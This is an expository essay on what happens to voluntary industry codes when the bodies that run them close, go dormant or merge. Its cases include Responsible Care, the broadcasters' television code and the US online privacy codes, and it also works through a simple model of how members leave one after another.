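# What happens to voluntary industry codes when the body that runs them closes

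## The parts of a voluntary code and what its sponsoring body supplies

A voluntary code is a written set of rules that companies accept although no law requires them to. Such codes exist in advertising, banking, chemicals, forestry, online privacy and many other industries, and recent examples include the safety commitments of AI developers. Most codes have a sponsoring body, which is an association, council or forum that owns, funds or administers the code. These bodies sometimes close, merge or run out of money, which may leave companies with rules that nobody administers. What happens to the rules depends largely on which jobs the body did and whether anyone else can do them.

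### Voluntary codes, co-regulation and law

Companies and governments use many names for voluntary codes. Industry Canada (1998), then the Canadian federal department for industry, described codes of conduct, codes of practice, guidelines and "non-regulatory agreements" all as commitments that companies or associations make to influence behaviour and that no legislation requires. A company that has publicly accepted a code is a signatory.

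*Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (1996), from Industry Canada's consumer office, calls the word "voluntary" something of a misnomer, because firms typically adopt a code when they face a threat such as a new law, a trade sanction or a boycott. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after a series of disasters had reduced public trust in the industry and made tighter regulation likely. Because such threats come from outside the sponsoring body, they can continue after it closes.

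A code's name does not determine its legal force. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, describes the scale that Australian governments use. Under self-regulation, the industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them. Under quasi-regulation, government presses businesses to comply but does not make the rules part of the law. Under co-regulation, the industry develops and runs the arrangement, and legislation makes it enforceable. The last category is ordinary legislation. Terry would drop quasi-regulation as a category for codes because he thinks a code is either law, backed by law, or not law.

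When an association closes, the code loses the body that wrote its rules, but any regulator that can enforce the code remains in place. If nobody outside the industry can enforce it, the closure can remove both the rule-writer and the enforcer.

Treasury's *What are industry codes of conduct?* explains that Australia also has a hybrid, in which the government can prescribe a voluntary code under competition law. A company chooses whether to join, but once it has joined, breaking the code is unlawful. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) says that codes left wholly to industry apply only to firms that sign up, and that it does not enforce them. A code written by a public agency can also be voluntary. Terry's example is the ePayments Code, which Australia's financial regulator wrote.

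### What the sponsoring body does

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Guidelines for developing a voluntary industry code of conduct* (2011), which the Australian state's consumer regulator based on the ACCC's own guidelines, gives a fairly complete account of what a sponsoring body does. Its first job is to write the code and revise it as the law and the market change. The guidelines include a sample of an independent review to take place every three years. Its second job is to keep a list of signatories. Publishing the list lets customers see who has promised what, and comparing it with the number of firms that could have signed gives a measure of coverage.

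Another part is the monitor, which checks whether signatories keep to the code. The sponsoring body may do this itself or hand it to a separate organisation. In the Victorian scheme, the monitor collects data on complaints, looks for problems that recur across firms, and publishes an annual report. Other designs spread the work more widely. Industry Canada described an Australian fruit-juice code under which a manufacturer who suspects a rival's juice of being impure can have an independent laboratory test it, so much of the checking does not depend on an association's staff.

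Complaint handling usually depends on the sponsoring body. Under the Victorian guidelines, a customer complains first to the company. If that fails, the complaint goes to the committee that administers the code, or to an independent decision-maker the committee appoints. The association can then review the result internally, and if the parties still disagree, the industry should sponsor an external reviewer. Only the first step, in which the company judges its own conduct, plainly works without a sponsoring body.

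A code can include a way around this. Canada's broadcasting regulator gave the cable television association the lead on consumer service standards, and the association set up a separate foundation to mediate disputes and refer the hard ones to a council with a neutral chair. Customers kept a right of appeal to the regulator. According to Industry Canada, they had rarely used it, but such an appeal is most valuable when the private bodies stop handling disputes.

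A code's sanctions can include warnings, corrective advertising, fines, free goods or services for the customer, and expulsion from the code or the association, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria. Most of these need somebody with the authority to impose them, and nobody can expel a company from an association that no longer exists. How much of the code remains enforceable depends on its legal basis. Terry reports two arrangements described by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator. In one, each company makes a contract with a central body that gives the body its power to enforce the code, so enforcement requires that body to exist. In the other, companies write the code into their contracts with customers, who can then enforce it themselves without a central body, at least under contracts they already hold.

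Many codes also come with a seal or a protected name. Canada's Eco-logo programme, for instance, let firms put a logo on products that met its standards. Somebody has to own such a mark, decide who may use it, and pursue those who use it without permission. If the owner stops doing this, the logo stays on the packaging, and customers have no easy way to learn that it no longer means what it did.

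The Victorian guidelines make the administering committee responsible for obtaining enough money from members to do this work. Australia's 1993 Franchising Code of Practice shows how a loss of funding can contribute to a code's failure. The government sponsored the code and promoted it as a model for other countries, and about 65% of franchise systems paid to join. Fourteen months into a two-year trial, the government ordered an independent review, which found that too few systems were covered and that the rules on conduct did not address the sector's serious problems. Within three years the code had failed. Terry attributes the failure to this criticism, a cut in government funding for the code's administration, and disputes within its governing council. Even with more funding, the code might still have left out about a third of the sector.

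### Text, promise, checking and practice

A voluntary code has four parts that can survive separately when the body that runs it closes. The text survives if somebody still publishes and maintains it. The promise survives if companies still say they follow it. The checking survives if somebody still monitors companies and can impose sanctions. The practice survives if companies still behave as the rules require, whether or not they say they follow the code or anyone monitors them.

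A code can lack some of these parts even while its sponsoring body is operating. Galexia's *Consumer Protection in the Communications Industry* (2008), a consultancy's issues paper on Australian telecoms, found that some of the industry's codes had no signatories, so no company had promised to follow them. For the others, the only apparent effect of signing was to bring a company under the compliance scheme of the industry association, Communications Alliance. On that account, signing would have had little visible effect if the scheme had ended.

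A closure can produce the same kind of gap. Suppose that forty self-storage companies set up a council that writes a code. Signatories must give customers sixty days' notice before raising the rent and send them an inventory before auctioning the contents of a unit. The council's two employees read a sample of contracts each year, take complaints, and can remove a company from the public list. After six years the larger companies stop paying their fees and the council closes. A retired member of its drafting committee keeps the code on a website and corrects it when the law changes. Thirty companies leave the line "we follow the Storage Code" on their booking pages.

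The code's text is still sound, and companies still display their promise to follow it. But with the sponsoring body gone, no one reviews their contracts, and a customer whose furniture was auctioned without an inventory can complain only to the company that sold it. A company that cuts its notice period to ten days keeps the promise on its booking page, because no one is left to remove the company from the list of members.

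Some of the thirty companies will probably keep giving sixty days' notice for years, if only because the period is built into their billing software or because they fear that the legislature will act if customers start to complain. Others will gradually stop. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which companies still comply, since the two people who used to collect the evidence have gone. The loss of checking therefore removes both a reason to comply and most of the information about whether companies do.

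### Closure, dormancy, merger, suspension and withdrawal

A sponsoring body can stop its work in several ways, with different effects on a code.

Closure is the straightforward case, in which the body dissolves or publicly stops operating, its staff leave, and all the work it did itself stops unless someone else takes it over. Closure at least has a date that signatories, customers and regulators can know.

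A dormant body still formally exists but no longer does its work. It may keep its registration, its website and even its seal. Dormancy is harder to spot than closure and arguably worse for customers, who may go on relying on a scheme that appears to be operating. The signs are mostly omissions, such as a missing annual report, a complaint left undecided, a list of signatories that hasn't been revised, or a failure to carry out a review that the code's own timetable called for.

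In a merger, a sponsoring body's functions may continue after the body itself ends. Another organisation takes over its staff, money and perhaps its code. An organisation that takes over the code is a successor body. It may run the code as before, add the rules to its own code, or quietly drop them. The merger announcement does not show which it will do.

Suspension means that the body halts a code or its enforcement and says or implies that the halt is temporary. The signatories' promise still stands during a suspension, but nobody enforces it. A suspension that never ends becomes hard to distinguish from dormancy.

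Finally, the sponsor may withdraw. An association can stop running a code but continue its lobbying and conferences, or an outside funder can leave while the association stays. The government partly withdrew in this second way when it reduced its funding for the franchising code.

A code lapses when nobody administers or enforces it any longer, whether or not anyone announces it, and this is the event that matters to customers. If the sponsoring body is dormant, the code lapses before the body closes, sometimes by years. After a well-run merger, the code may not lapse at all.

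### What official guidance says about the end

Official guidance from Consumer Affairs Victoria says that "an effective code relies on a strong industry association" and that a significant proportion of the industry should support that association. Industry Canada found that codes tend to work best in a stable industry that has a strong association and a fairly small number of similar-sized companies, and that faces a credible threat of government action. The ACCC advises industries to consider the association's role, a committee to oversee the code, and the cost of setting up and administering the code.

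The Victorian guidelines cover details such as committee terms and complaint deadlines, but not what should happen to the code if the association winds up or wants to hand it over. The ACCC's advice page and Industry Canada's 1996 paper don't cover this either. The closest any of them comes is a question in the Victorian checklist for the three-yearly review, on whether the administering body has enough funding to fulfil its responsibilities. The answer could give early warning of trouble, but only if somebody carries out the review.

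The guidance goes further where a regulator formally approves codes. ASIC reissued its guide, *RG 183 Codes of conduct for the financial services and credit sectors*, in December 2025. According to Insurance Business' *ASIC updates code guidance for financial services and credit*, an applicant for approval must now describe the financial and operational support available to the code's administrator, and ASIC may revoke approval if a code no longer substantially meets the criteria.

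European privacy law addresses the loss of a monitor. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019), from the board of the EU's data protection authorities, require an approved code for private companies to have an accredited monitoring body. They advise the code's owner to set out in the code what happens if a regulator revokes that accreditation. If the code had only one monitor, it may be suspended or permanently withdrawn. This is nearly the reverse of the storage example, because the approved code may end when the checking does, and companies cannot rely on it indefinitely as a credential. However, the provision concerns a monitor that loses its accreditation, which is a narrower event than the disappearance of the association that owns the code.

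Associations may still plan for their own closure. An association's constitution, or the general law on companies and associations, usually determines who receives the remaining money and property, but neither necessarily determines who will handle complaints.

### The limits of the evidence

The evidence on what happens to codes after their sponsoring bodies close or go dormant consists of case histories. A body that closes stops publishing reports and may let its website expire, and a dormant one has little reason to announce that it is inactive. Outsiders have to reconstruct what happened, and they do so when they have a motive. The franchising code is well documented because the government had publicly backed and funded it and then commissioned a review. An advocacy group did much of the work of documenting the United States online privacy codes of 1997 to 2008.

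There is also no denominator. Terry cites a 1997 Australian government report that put the number of codes, standards and specifications at more than 30,000. That figure mixes voluntary with mandatory instruments and is not a census of closed codes, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of closure or of survival after closure. Case histories can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The sample probably underrepresents cases in which a small association stops answering its post and its code lapses unrecorded.

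## Why sponsoring bodies close or go dormant

The closest thing to a count of closed and dormant sponsoring bodies is a study of international organisations, which also depend on members who can stop paying or attending. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their member states, from 1948 to 2013. About 52% were functioning, nearly 38% were what she calls zombies, and about 10% were dead.

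Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. Gray classed an organisation as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less with one another than a standard economic model predicts from their incomes, distance apart, language and colonial history. Some organisations alternated between active and dormant periods. The Arab Maghreb Union went dormant four months after its founding in 1988, held some meetings until 1994, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

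These shares apply only partly to voluntary codes, mainly because of the trade test. A body with a hard-working secretariat can count as a zombie if its members quarrel, and a nearly idle one can count as alive if its members happen to trade a lot. Whether a code's sponsoring body is dormant depends only on the body's own work. The members of Gray's organisations are also governments, which rarely leave, whereas a company can leave an association by not renewing its subscription. Private bodies therefore probably close outright more often than the organisations Gray studied, though this is a guess.

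Even for international organisations, estimates of how many die depend on the method. *Death of international organizations*, which covers intergovernmental bodies from 1815 to 2015, found that more than a third have died. This share is much higher than Gray's 10%, but the paper covers a longer period and counts every organisation that ended, while Gray's shares describe organisations across the years of her study.

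Gray's method for spotting dormancy applies to industry codes better than her percentages do. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past record. For a code, outputs would include audits and decided complaints. Among organisations with low output, she distinguishes those whose members do not want them to act from those that lack the staff or skill to do what their members want. More money can help only the second group. In her earlier study, organisations that could attract good staff and were free to make policy tended to stay active. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, had trouble filling senior posts at its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, where living conditions had worsened since the organisation was founded.

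### A weaker threat of regulation

Companies usually adopt codes under outside pressure, so a body can lose support when the pressure weakens. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they had emerged in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Her main example is the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's US association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

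If public opinion recovers or legislators turn to something else, a company has less to lose by leaving a code, as seems to have happened at the Network Advertising Initiative, a US privacy code for online advertisers. BBB National Programs' *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation* argues nearly the opposite, that self-regulation becomes more useful during deregulation. BBB National Programs runs such schemes, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it could be right about industries whose customers want some assurance when legal protections weaken, because the pressure then comes from customers instead of the government.

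Outside pressure also affects whether members keep their commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

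These findings suggest that a stronger threat of sanctions is not always good for a code. The threat may bring companies in, but some will have joined only to make it go away. Routine inspection seems to do more for compliance, but a sponsoring body has no control over how much inspection the government pays for.

### How one exit can lead to the next

A body can also fail while most of its members still value the code. Suppose that running the code costs a fixed amount F each year, for staff, audits and complaints, and that n firms share this cost equally. A firm that gets a yearly value v from taking part stays as long as

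$$v \geq \frac{F}{n}$$

Here v includes only what the firm would lose by leaving. Preventing a burdensome law may be worth a great deal to a company, but the company benefits whether or not it pays, unless its departure makes the law more likely. Nash notes the same problem with lobbying, since firms can get many of the collective benefits of a trade association without joining it.

Suppose a sponsoring body costs $12 million to run and twelve firms split the cost equally. The code is worth a different amount to each firm. In millions of dollars, the values are 0.9, 1.05, 1.15, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm's fee is $1 million, so the firm that values the code at $0.9 million leaves. The other eleven must then pay about $1.09 million each, which is more than the code is worth to the next firm, so it leaves too. Each departure raises the fee above what the code is worth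 to another firm, until no firms remain.

| Firms remaining | Fee per firm ($ million) | Lowest value among them ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 5.00 |

In every row, the fee is more than the code is worth to the firm that values it least, so every firm eventually leaves. Yet the code was worth $26 million a year to the twelve firms together, more than twice its cost. Even the last four firms together valued it at $14.5 million and could have kept it running if they had agreed to pay unequal amounts.

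A stronger threat of regulation might add $0.2 million to each firm's value. The lowest value would then be $1.1 million, which is above the original fee, so all twelve firms would stay. If the threat later faded and the $0.2 million were lost, the whole chain of exits would begin, even though no firm's opinion of the code had changed much.

The exits in the illustration continue until no firms are left because the values are close together. If the fourth-lowest value had been $1.35 million instead of $1.3 million, the exits would have stopped with nine firms paying $1.33 million each. A real association might lose its least committed members and then settle at a smaller size.

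Charging each firm in proportion to the value it receives would also prevent the exits. With a total value of $26 million and a cost of $12 million, each firm would pay about 46 cents per dollar of value, ranging from about $0.42 million for the firm with the lowest value to about $2.3 million for the one with the highest. Every firm would come out ahead as long as the total value stayed above $12 million. But only the firm knows how much value it receives, and it has a reason to understate it. An association could charge by sales instead, but sales can be a poor guide, since a small company with a famous brand may care more about the industry's reputation than a large one that sells only to other manufacturers.

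The five firms with the highest values would pay more than under equal fees, but they might accept this. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a company like Du Pont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would join a code even if others took advantage of its effort. A code that relies on one or two such companies is safe if small firms leave, but vulnerable if one of those companies changes its mind or its chief executive.

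The body could also cut its costs. If it cut them from $12 million to $10.8 million before any firm left, the fee would be $0.9 million per firm and all twelve would stay. But the most likely savings are in audits and complaint handling, which are the main ways the body enforces the code. A body that keeps cutting these to keep its members may never close, but it will end up dormant.

Departures do not always weaken a body. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) found that some withdrawals by states speed an organisation's death, while the withdrawal of a region's dominant power can prompt reform or bring countries back. A large company that threatens to leave an association may be bargaining over the rules or the fees. The participation condition leaves out this bargaining because it treats F and the code's terms as given.

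### Poor performers and public embarrassment

A scandal can help bring a code into being. The 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, was one of the disasters that led to Responsible Care. A scandal about the code itself is more dangerous to the sponsoring body. If the public learns that members behave no better than anyone else, membership loses much of its value to the companies that do comply.

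In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three ways a code can get into this position. Under adverse selection, poor performers join to look better than they are. Under moral hazard, firms join and then neglect the work because nobody can see what they do. Under free riding, firms let others bear the cost of improving the industry's reputation. Lenox draws partly on Lenox and Nash (2003), which compares adverse selection in four trade association programmes.

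Responsible Care is the most detailed test of whether such problems occur. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside verification and had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

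King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The emissions data came from reports that companies must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility would normally emit in a given year for its size and branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than this counted as a poor performer.

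Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, which fits the idea that companies join when they have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. So there is weak evidence that the programme slowed its members down, and stronger evidence that it didn't speed them up, since none of the models showed a benefit.

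One reason for caution is that members may have reported their emissions more accurately and therefore looked dirtier at the start. Another is that the study measured only routine toxic emissions, while the codes also covered transport, worker safety and emergency planning. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990 as non-members sped up and members kept roughly to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

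The code's weakness did not drive members away. King and Lenox found no evidence that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join, and membership grew. A sponsoring body can apparently stay healthy for years while its code fails to improve members' conduct, provided that membership still brings them other benefits, such as a better image or a voice in lobbying.

Public criticism seems to have changed the programme without closing it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply to the research that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The trade journalist Nick Basta also describes compulsory compliance and auditing as later additions. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King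 cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He is not a neutral source on this, but the reforms match what he and Lenox had recommended.

According to King, the more successful programmes can call on pressure from government or campaign groups to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The American nuclear power industry had the first two. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox think the regulator's power made the difference, although they add that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition between them, which would have made cooperation easier in any case.

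### Lawsuits and the broadcasters' code

Third-party checks and sanctions may strengthen a code, but they can also create legal trouble, because a code is an agreement among competitors and antitrust law restricts such agreements. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992), an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, names free riding and antitrust as the main obstacles to industry self-regulation. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's weak control over its members to antitrust law. An association may therefore have to choose between tolerating free riders and risking a lawsuit.

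The US broadcasters' code is a reverse case, because the code ended but the association that ran it survived. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) had run a television code since March 1952 and kept it up to date; *The Television Code* (1976) was the nineteenth edition. The code set standards for programmes and advertising, and stations did not have to subscribe. Its advertising rules limited the minutes of commercials per hour and the number of commercials, and restricted commercials that advertised more than one product.

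The code's programme rules had already been challenged in court, though its advertising rules proved to be the greater danger. In 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, described an agreement among the three networks, the federal broadcasting regulator and the NAB that let the NAB's code board act as a national board of censors. An appeals court later set that judgment aside.

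In June 1979 the U.S. Department of Justice sued the NAB, alleging that those rules restrained trade. The commercial stakes were large, since the networks had earned more than $3.2 billion from advertising in 1977. A cap on commercials means fewer interruptions for viewers, but it also means that competing broadcasters have agreed to restrict the supply of advertising time, which tends to raise its price. The rule on multiple products could increase demand, because a company that could not advertise two products in one commercial might have to buy two.

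On 3 March 1982, in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted the government's motion in part. He held that the multiple-product rule was unlawful per se, meaning that the government did not have to prove the rule had actually harmed competition. The parties then settled and filed a consent judgment in July, without any admission by the NAB. The court entered the judgment on 23 November.

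A children's television group, ACT, asked Judge Greene to reject the settlement in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* insofar as it struck down the limits on commercials during children's programmes. Greene replied that he sympathised with the aim of protecting children from excessive advertising, but that a good aim did not entitle broadcasters to jointly limit the supply of commercial time. The NAB gave up the code and was able to carry on as the industry's trade association because it had other work, such as lobbying, whereas a council set up only to run the code would have had nothing left to do.

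The antitrust risk depends heavily on what a code's rules cover. *The Ethics of Trade Association Codes of Ethics* (Katz, 2014) describes four cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against associations whose codes stopped members from offering discounts, soliciting one another's clients, running comparative advertisements or recruiting one another's staff. Italy's competition authority fined the national bar council over a rule against charging less than a minimum fee. Katz also warns against barriers to new competitors and innovative practices, but sees no problem with a ban on false or misleading advertising. The FTC has also said that enforcers have become more receptive to self-regulation over time.

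A lawsuit can close a body even if it would have won the case. The risk of legal costs and damages makes membership worth less to every firm at once, and a small body may be unable to afford its defence. GARM, an alliance of advertisers, closed in 2024 soon after a company sued it and before any court had ruled. The NAB, by contrast, fought its case for three years.

### When a new law takes over the work

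A law that imposes the same duties as a code can leave the sponsoring body without a purpose. Companies have little reason to pay for a private complaints panel if a public agency handles the same complaints, or for a code meant to prevent a law that has passed. This is the least damaging reason for a body to close, as long as the law covers what the code covered.

Organisations that lose their main purpose often find other work. Gray (2026) describes how the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, created in 1948 to coordinate American aid under the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when the aid wound down. Its members kept meeting although it produced less, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with new work in economic policy and data collection. A trade association in the same position may survive comfortably, but its new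 plans might not include the old code.

A law does not necessarily make a private body redundant either. Tasman Asia Pacific's *Proprietary Medicines Association of Australia Code of Practice* describes an advertising code for non-prescription medicines that the Media Council of Australia administered. The government put several of the code's clauses into regulations in 1991, but the council kept running the code until the council itself stopped operating in 1996. Tasman Asia Pacific does not say why the council stopped, so the regulations may have had nothing to do with its closure.

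The Proprietary Medicines Association then tried to take over the council's role, and was later joined by an association for complementary medicines. The plan failed because the two associations did not cover the whole industry and could not bind non-members. They withdrew their application and asked for legal backing. In December 1997 the government amended the regulations to support the code and authorized the two associations to approve advertisements before publication.

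## United States online privacy codes, 1997 to 2008

Between 1997 and 2000, American business groups set up five prominent bodies to promote or enforce codes on handling personal information. By the end of 2002, four of them had closed or nearly stopped work, and the fifth stopped taking applicants in 2007. Gellman and Dixon reconstructed this history in *Many Failures* (2011), largely from FTC documents and archived copies of the bodies' websites.

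Gellman and Dixon's history is the main source on most of these bodies, and it comes from an interested party. Its publisher was the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that Dixon ran. Eight months earlier, the group had urged the FTC to stop supporting self-regulation of privacy and had attached an early version of the history as evidence (World Privacy Forum, 2011). Gellman and Dixon also treat the disappearance of a self-regulatory body as a failure in itself. That seems wrong when a law has taken over the body's work, which is the reason one of the five bodies gave for closing.

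### The Individual Reference Services Group

Look-up services sell information that identifies people or shows where they live. Lawyers use them to find witnesses and heirs, and the police use them to find fugitives. According to CDIA, the US credit bureaus' trade association, three senators asked the FTC to study these services, and the FTC held a public workshop in June 1997. At the workshop, the companies announced that they had formed the Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG) and would write their own rules. FTC staff worked with them on the rules.

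The group had fourteen members, including the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and Trans Union and the data companies Acxiom and Lexis-Nexis. They agreed to limit the distribution of non-public information about individuals, and to supply it to other look-up services only if those services adopted or complied with the same principles. This gave companies outside the group a reason to comply, because credit bureaus were an important source of the data.

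The principles called for a yearly "assurance review" of each member's compliance, with a public summary. Gellman and Dixon found letters on the group's website suggesting that at least some members had been reviewed. The site did not include the reports, so Gellman and Dixon could not judge how thorough the reviews were.

The FTC told Congress that the code's principles were "innovative and far-reaching" and that the group should have a chance to show they worked. Its main reservation was that people could not see the public-record information the services held on them, and so could not find mistakes in it. The group agreed to revisit the issue after eighteen months.

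In September 2001 the group announced that it was closing. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said it made no sense to keep a self-regulatory programme "when this information is now regulated under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act". That 1999 law limited what financial institutions could do with their customers' personal information.

Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive. They argue that the Act covers companies that offer financial products or services, which the look-up services did not offer, and that it had already been law for almost two years. In their view, the members no longer feared legislation and had lost interest in paying for an expensive organisation. They attribute this to unnamed reports from the time.

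### What the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covered

Plesser claimed that the Act regulated the information, while Gellman and Dixon reply that it did not regulate the companies. Both could be true, because the Act also restricts what other companies may do with data they receive from a financial institution.

Gellman and Dixon's history leaves out a lawsuit that helps to settle the matter. Chief Marketer's *Credit Bureaus Seek Relief From FTC Rules* reported that in 2000 the IRSG, Trans Union and Experian each sued over the rules that the FTC and other agencies had written under the Act. The IRSG's case concerned "credit header" data, meaning the name, address, phone number and Social Security number at the top of a credit report. The industry argued that these details identify people and are not financial information. It had also warned the agencies that the rules would restrict data that companies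 used to fight fraud and find missing people.

On 30 April 2001, Judge Huvelle of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the agencies on every count in *Individual Reference Services Group, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2001). She upheld rules under which even a name or address counts as financial information if a customer gives it to a financial institution to obtain a financial product. She noted that no federal statute had covered credit header data before the Act. She also held that Trans Union was itself a financial institution, because federal banking rules listed credit bureau services as closely related to banking. CNN Money (2001) reported that she accepted none of the industry's arguments, including one based on free speech.

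Gellman and Dixon are therefore wrong about at least one member. The ruling names fourteen members, and its reasoning would also apply to Equifax, another credit bureau. The rest were mostly data and information companies. Lexis-Nexis, for example, used information from credit bureaus in a service for finding people's addresses. Under the Act, a company that receives protected data from a financial institution can generally pass it on to an outsider only if the institution could lawfully have done so itself. So the Act applied to part of Lexis-Nexis's business even if the company was not a financial institution.

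The timing also fits Plesser's explanation better than Gellman and Dixon suggest. Although the Act passed in November 1999, companies did not have to comply fully with the rules until 1 July 2001, about two months before the group announced its closure. The group had fourteen members in early 1999 and the court listed fourteen in 2001, so there is no sign that members had been leaving one by one. They may still have lost interest, since a company can stay on a membership list for some time after deciding that the body isn't worth its cost.

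Still, Plesser overstated the Act's reach. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Personal Information* (2006) that the Act's privacy rules applied to data resellers only if they were financial institutions or held data that came from one. The Act's data-security rules applied only to resellers that were financial institutions. Majoras (2005), then chair of the FTC, told senators that no single federal law governed all uses of consumer information. The IRSG's principles had covered non-public information in general, which can include data from sources such as subscription lists.

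The Act did not replace the yearly reviews either. According to GAO, the FTC enforced the privacy laws against data resellers by investigating complaints and other leads, but it did not routinely examine those companies. It also could not impose civil penalties under the Act's privacy rules. After the closure, binding law covered part of what the code had covered, but apparently nobody routinely checked compliance.

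In 2005 security breaches at ChoicePoint and LexisNexis, both members of the IRSG in 2001, led to a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives. OODA Loop (2005), summarising a press report, noted that neither company was subject to the security requirements for financial institutions. It is impossible to say whether the old reviews would have prevented the breaches, partly because so little is known about what the reviewers examined. The FTC could still use other laws, and in January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million in compensation to settle charges over its security and record-handling.

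### The Privacy Leadership Initiative and BBBOnline

IBM, Procter & Gamble, Ford, AT&T and other large companies formed the Privacy Leadership Initiative in June 2000, soon after the FTC recommended that Congress pass an online privacy law. In 2001 the initiative announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect their own privacy online. It also planned to write a model "etiquette" for exchanging personal information and to help businesses set up privacy programmes. The plans that Gellman and Dixon reproduce include no audits or complaints procedure.

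The initiative lasted about two years, although it had described its educational work as a multi-year effort. In mid-2002, as the threat of regulation faded, it handed its activities to established business groups. BBBOnline, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, took over the initiative's consumer website. By January 2008 the site had content on whether microwave popcorn can cause lung disease. By 2011 it was controlled by a company that also published websites about rabbits and pet birds.

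BBBOnline already had its own privacy programme, announced in 1998. The Clinton administration and businesses had wanted a major self-regulatory scheme, partly in response to European privacy initiatives. The programme had much stronger checks than most others at the time. A company that wanted the BBBOnline seal had to post a privacy notice and keep to it, verify its security measures, and accept independent verification by BBBOnline. It also had to take part in a dispute service, which published statistics on its work and had seventeen pages of procedures.

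In 2000, under pressure from the company named in a complaint, the dispute service withdrew its decision and issued one more favourable to that company. Still, the service gave customers somewhere to complain, and its statistics gave outsiders some evidence of its work.

By 2000, 244 companies, a tiny fraction of those online, had licences to display BBBOnline's seal on more than 450 websites. Gellman and Dixon found no later figures. They suspect that the strict requirements put companies off and that the programme ended for lack of support, though they say the specific reasons are unclear. BBBOnline continued with other work, much as the National Association of Broadcasters did after giving up its television code.

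In 2011, about four years after the privacy programme stopped taking applications, some companies, including Equifax, still referred customers to it in their privacy policies, although it could no longer help them.

The Privacy Leadership Initiative at least arranged for somebody to take over its work. However, its members AT&T, IBM and Procter & Gamble had also been founding sponsors of BBBOnline's privacy programme. A successor that relies on some of the same companies may lose their support for the same reasons. The initiative's work might have lasted longer with an organisation that had separate funding or needed the material for its own purposes.

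### The Online Privacy Alliance

Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, created the Online Privacy Alliance in 1998. Its members included more than sixty international companies and associations. It published guidelines of about 530 words on what a website's privacy policy should contain, and longer guidelines on how to enforce self-regulation. Industry representatives cited its principles to the FTC, and the alliance took part in an FTC workshop in November 1999. Gellman and Dixon do not describe the alliance itself monitoring its members.

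Unlike the IRSG, the alliance seems to have faded away without a closing date. Gellman and Dixon had to trace its decline through archived copies of its website. In early 2004, the two newest items in its news section dated from March 2002 and November 2001. Four years later, the site carried two press stories from 2006 but still listed no alliance activity after 2001.

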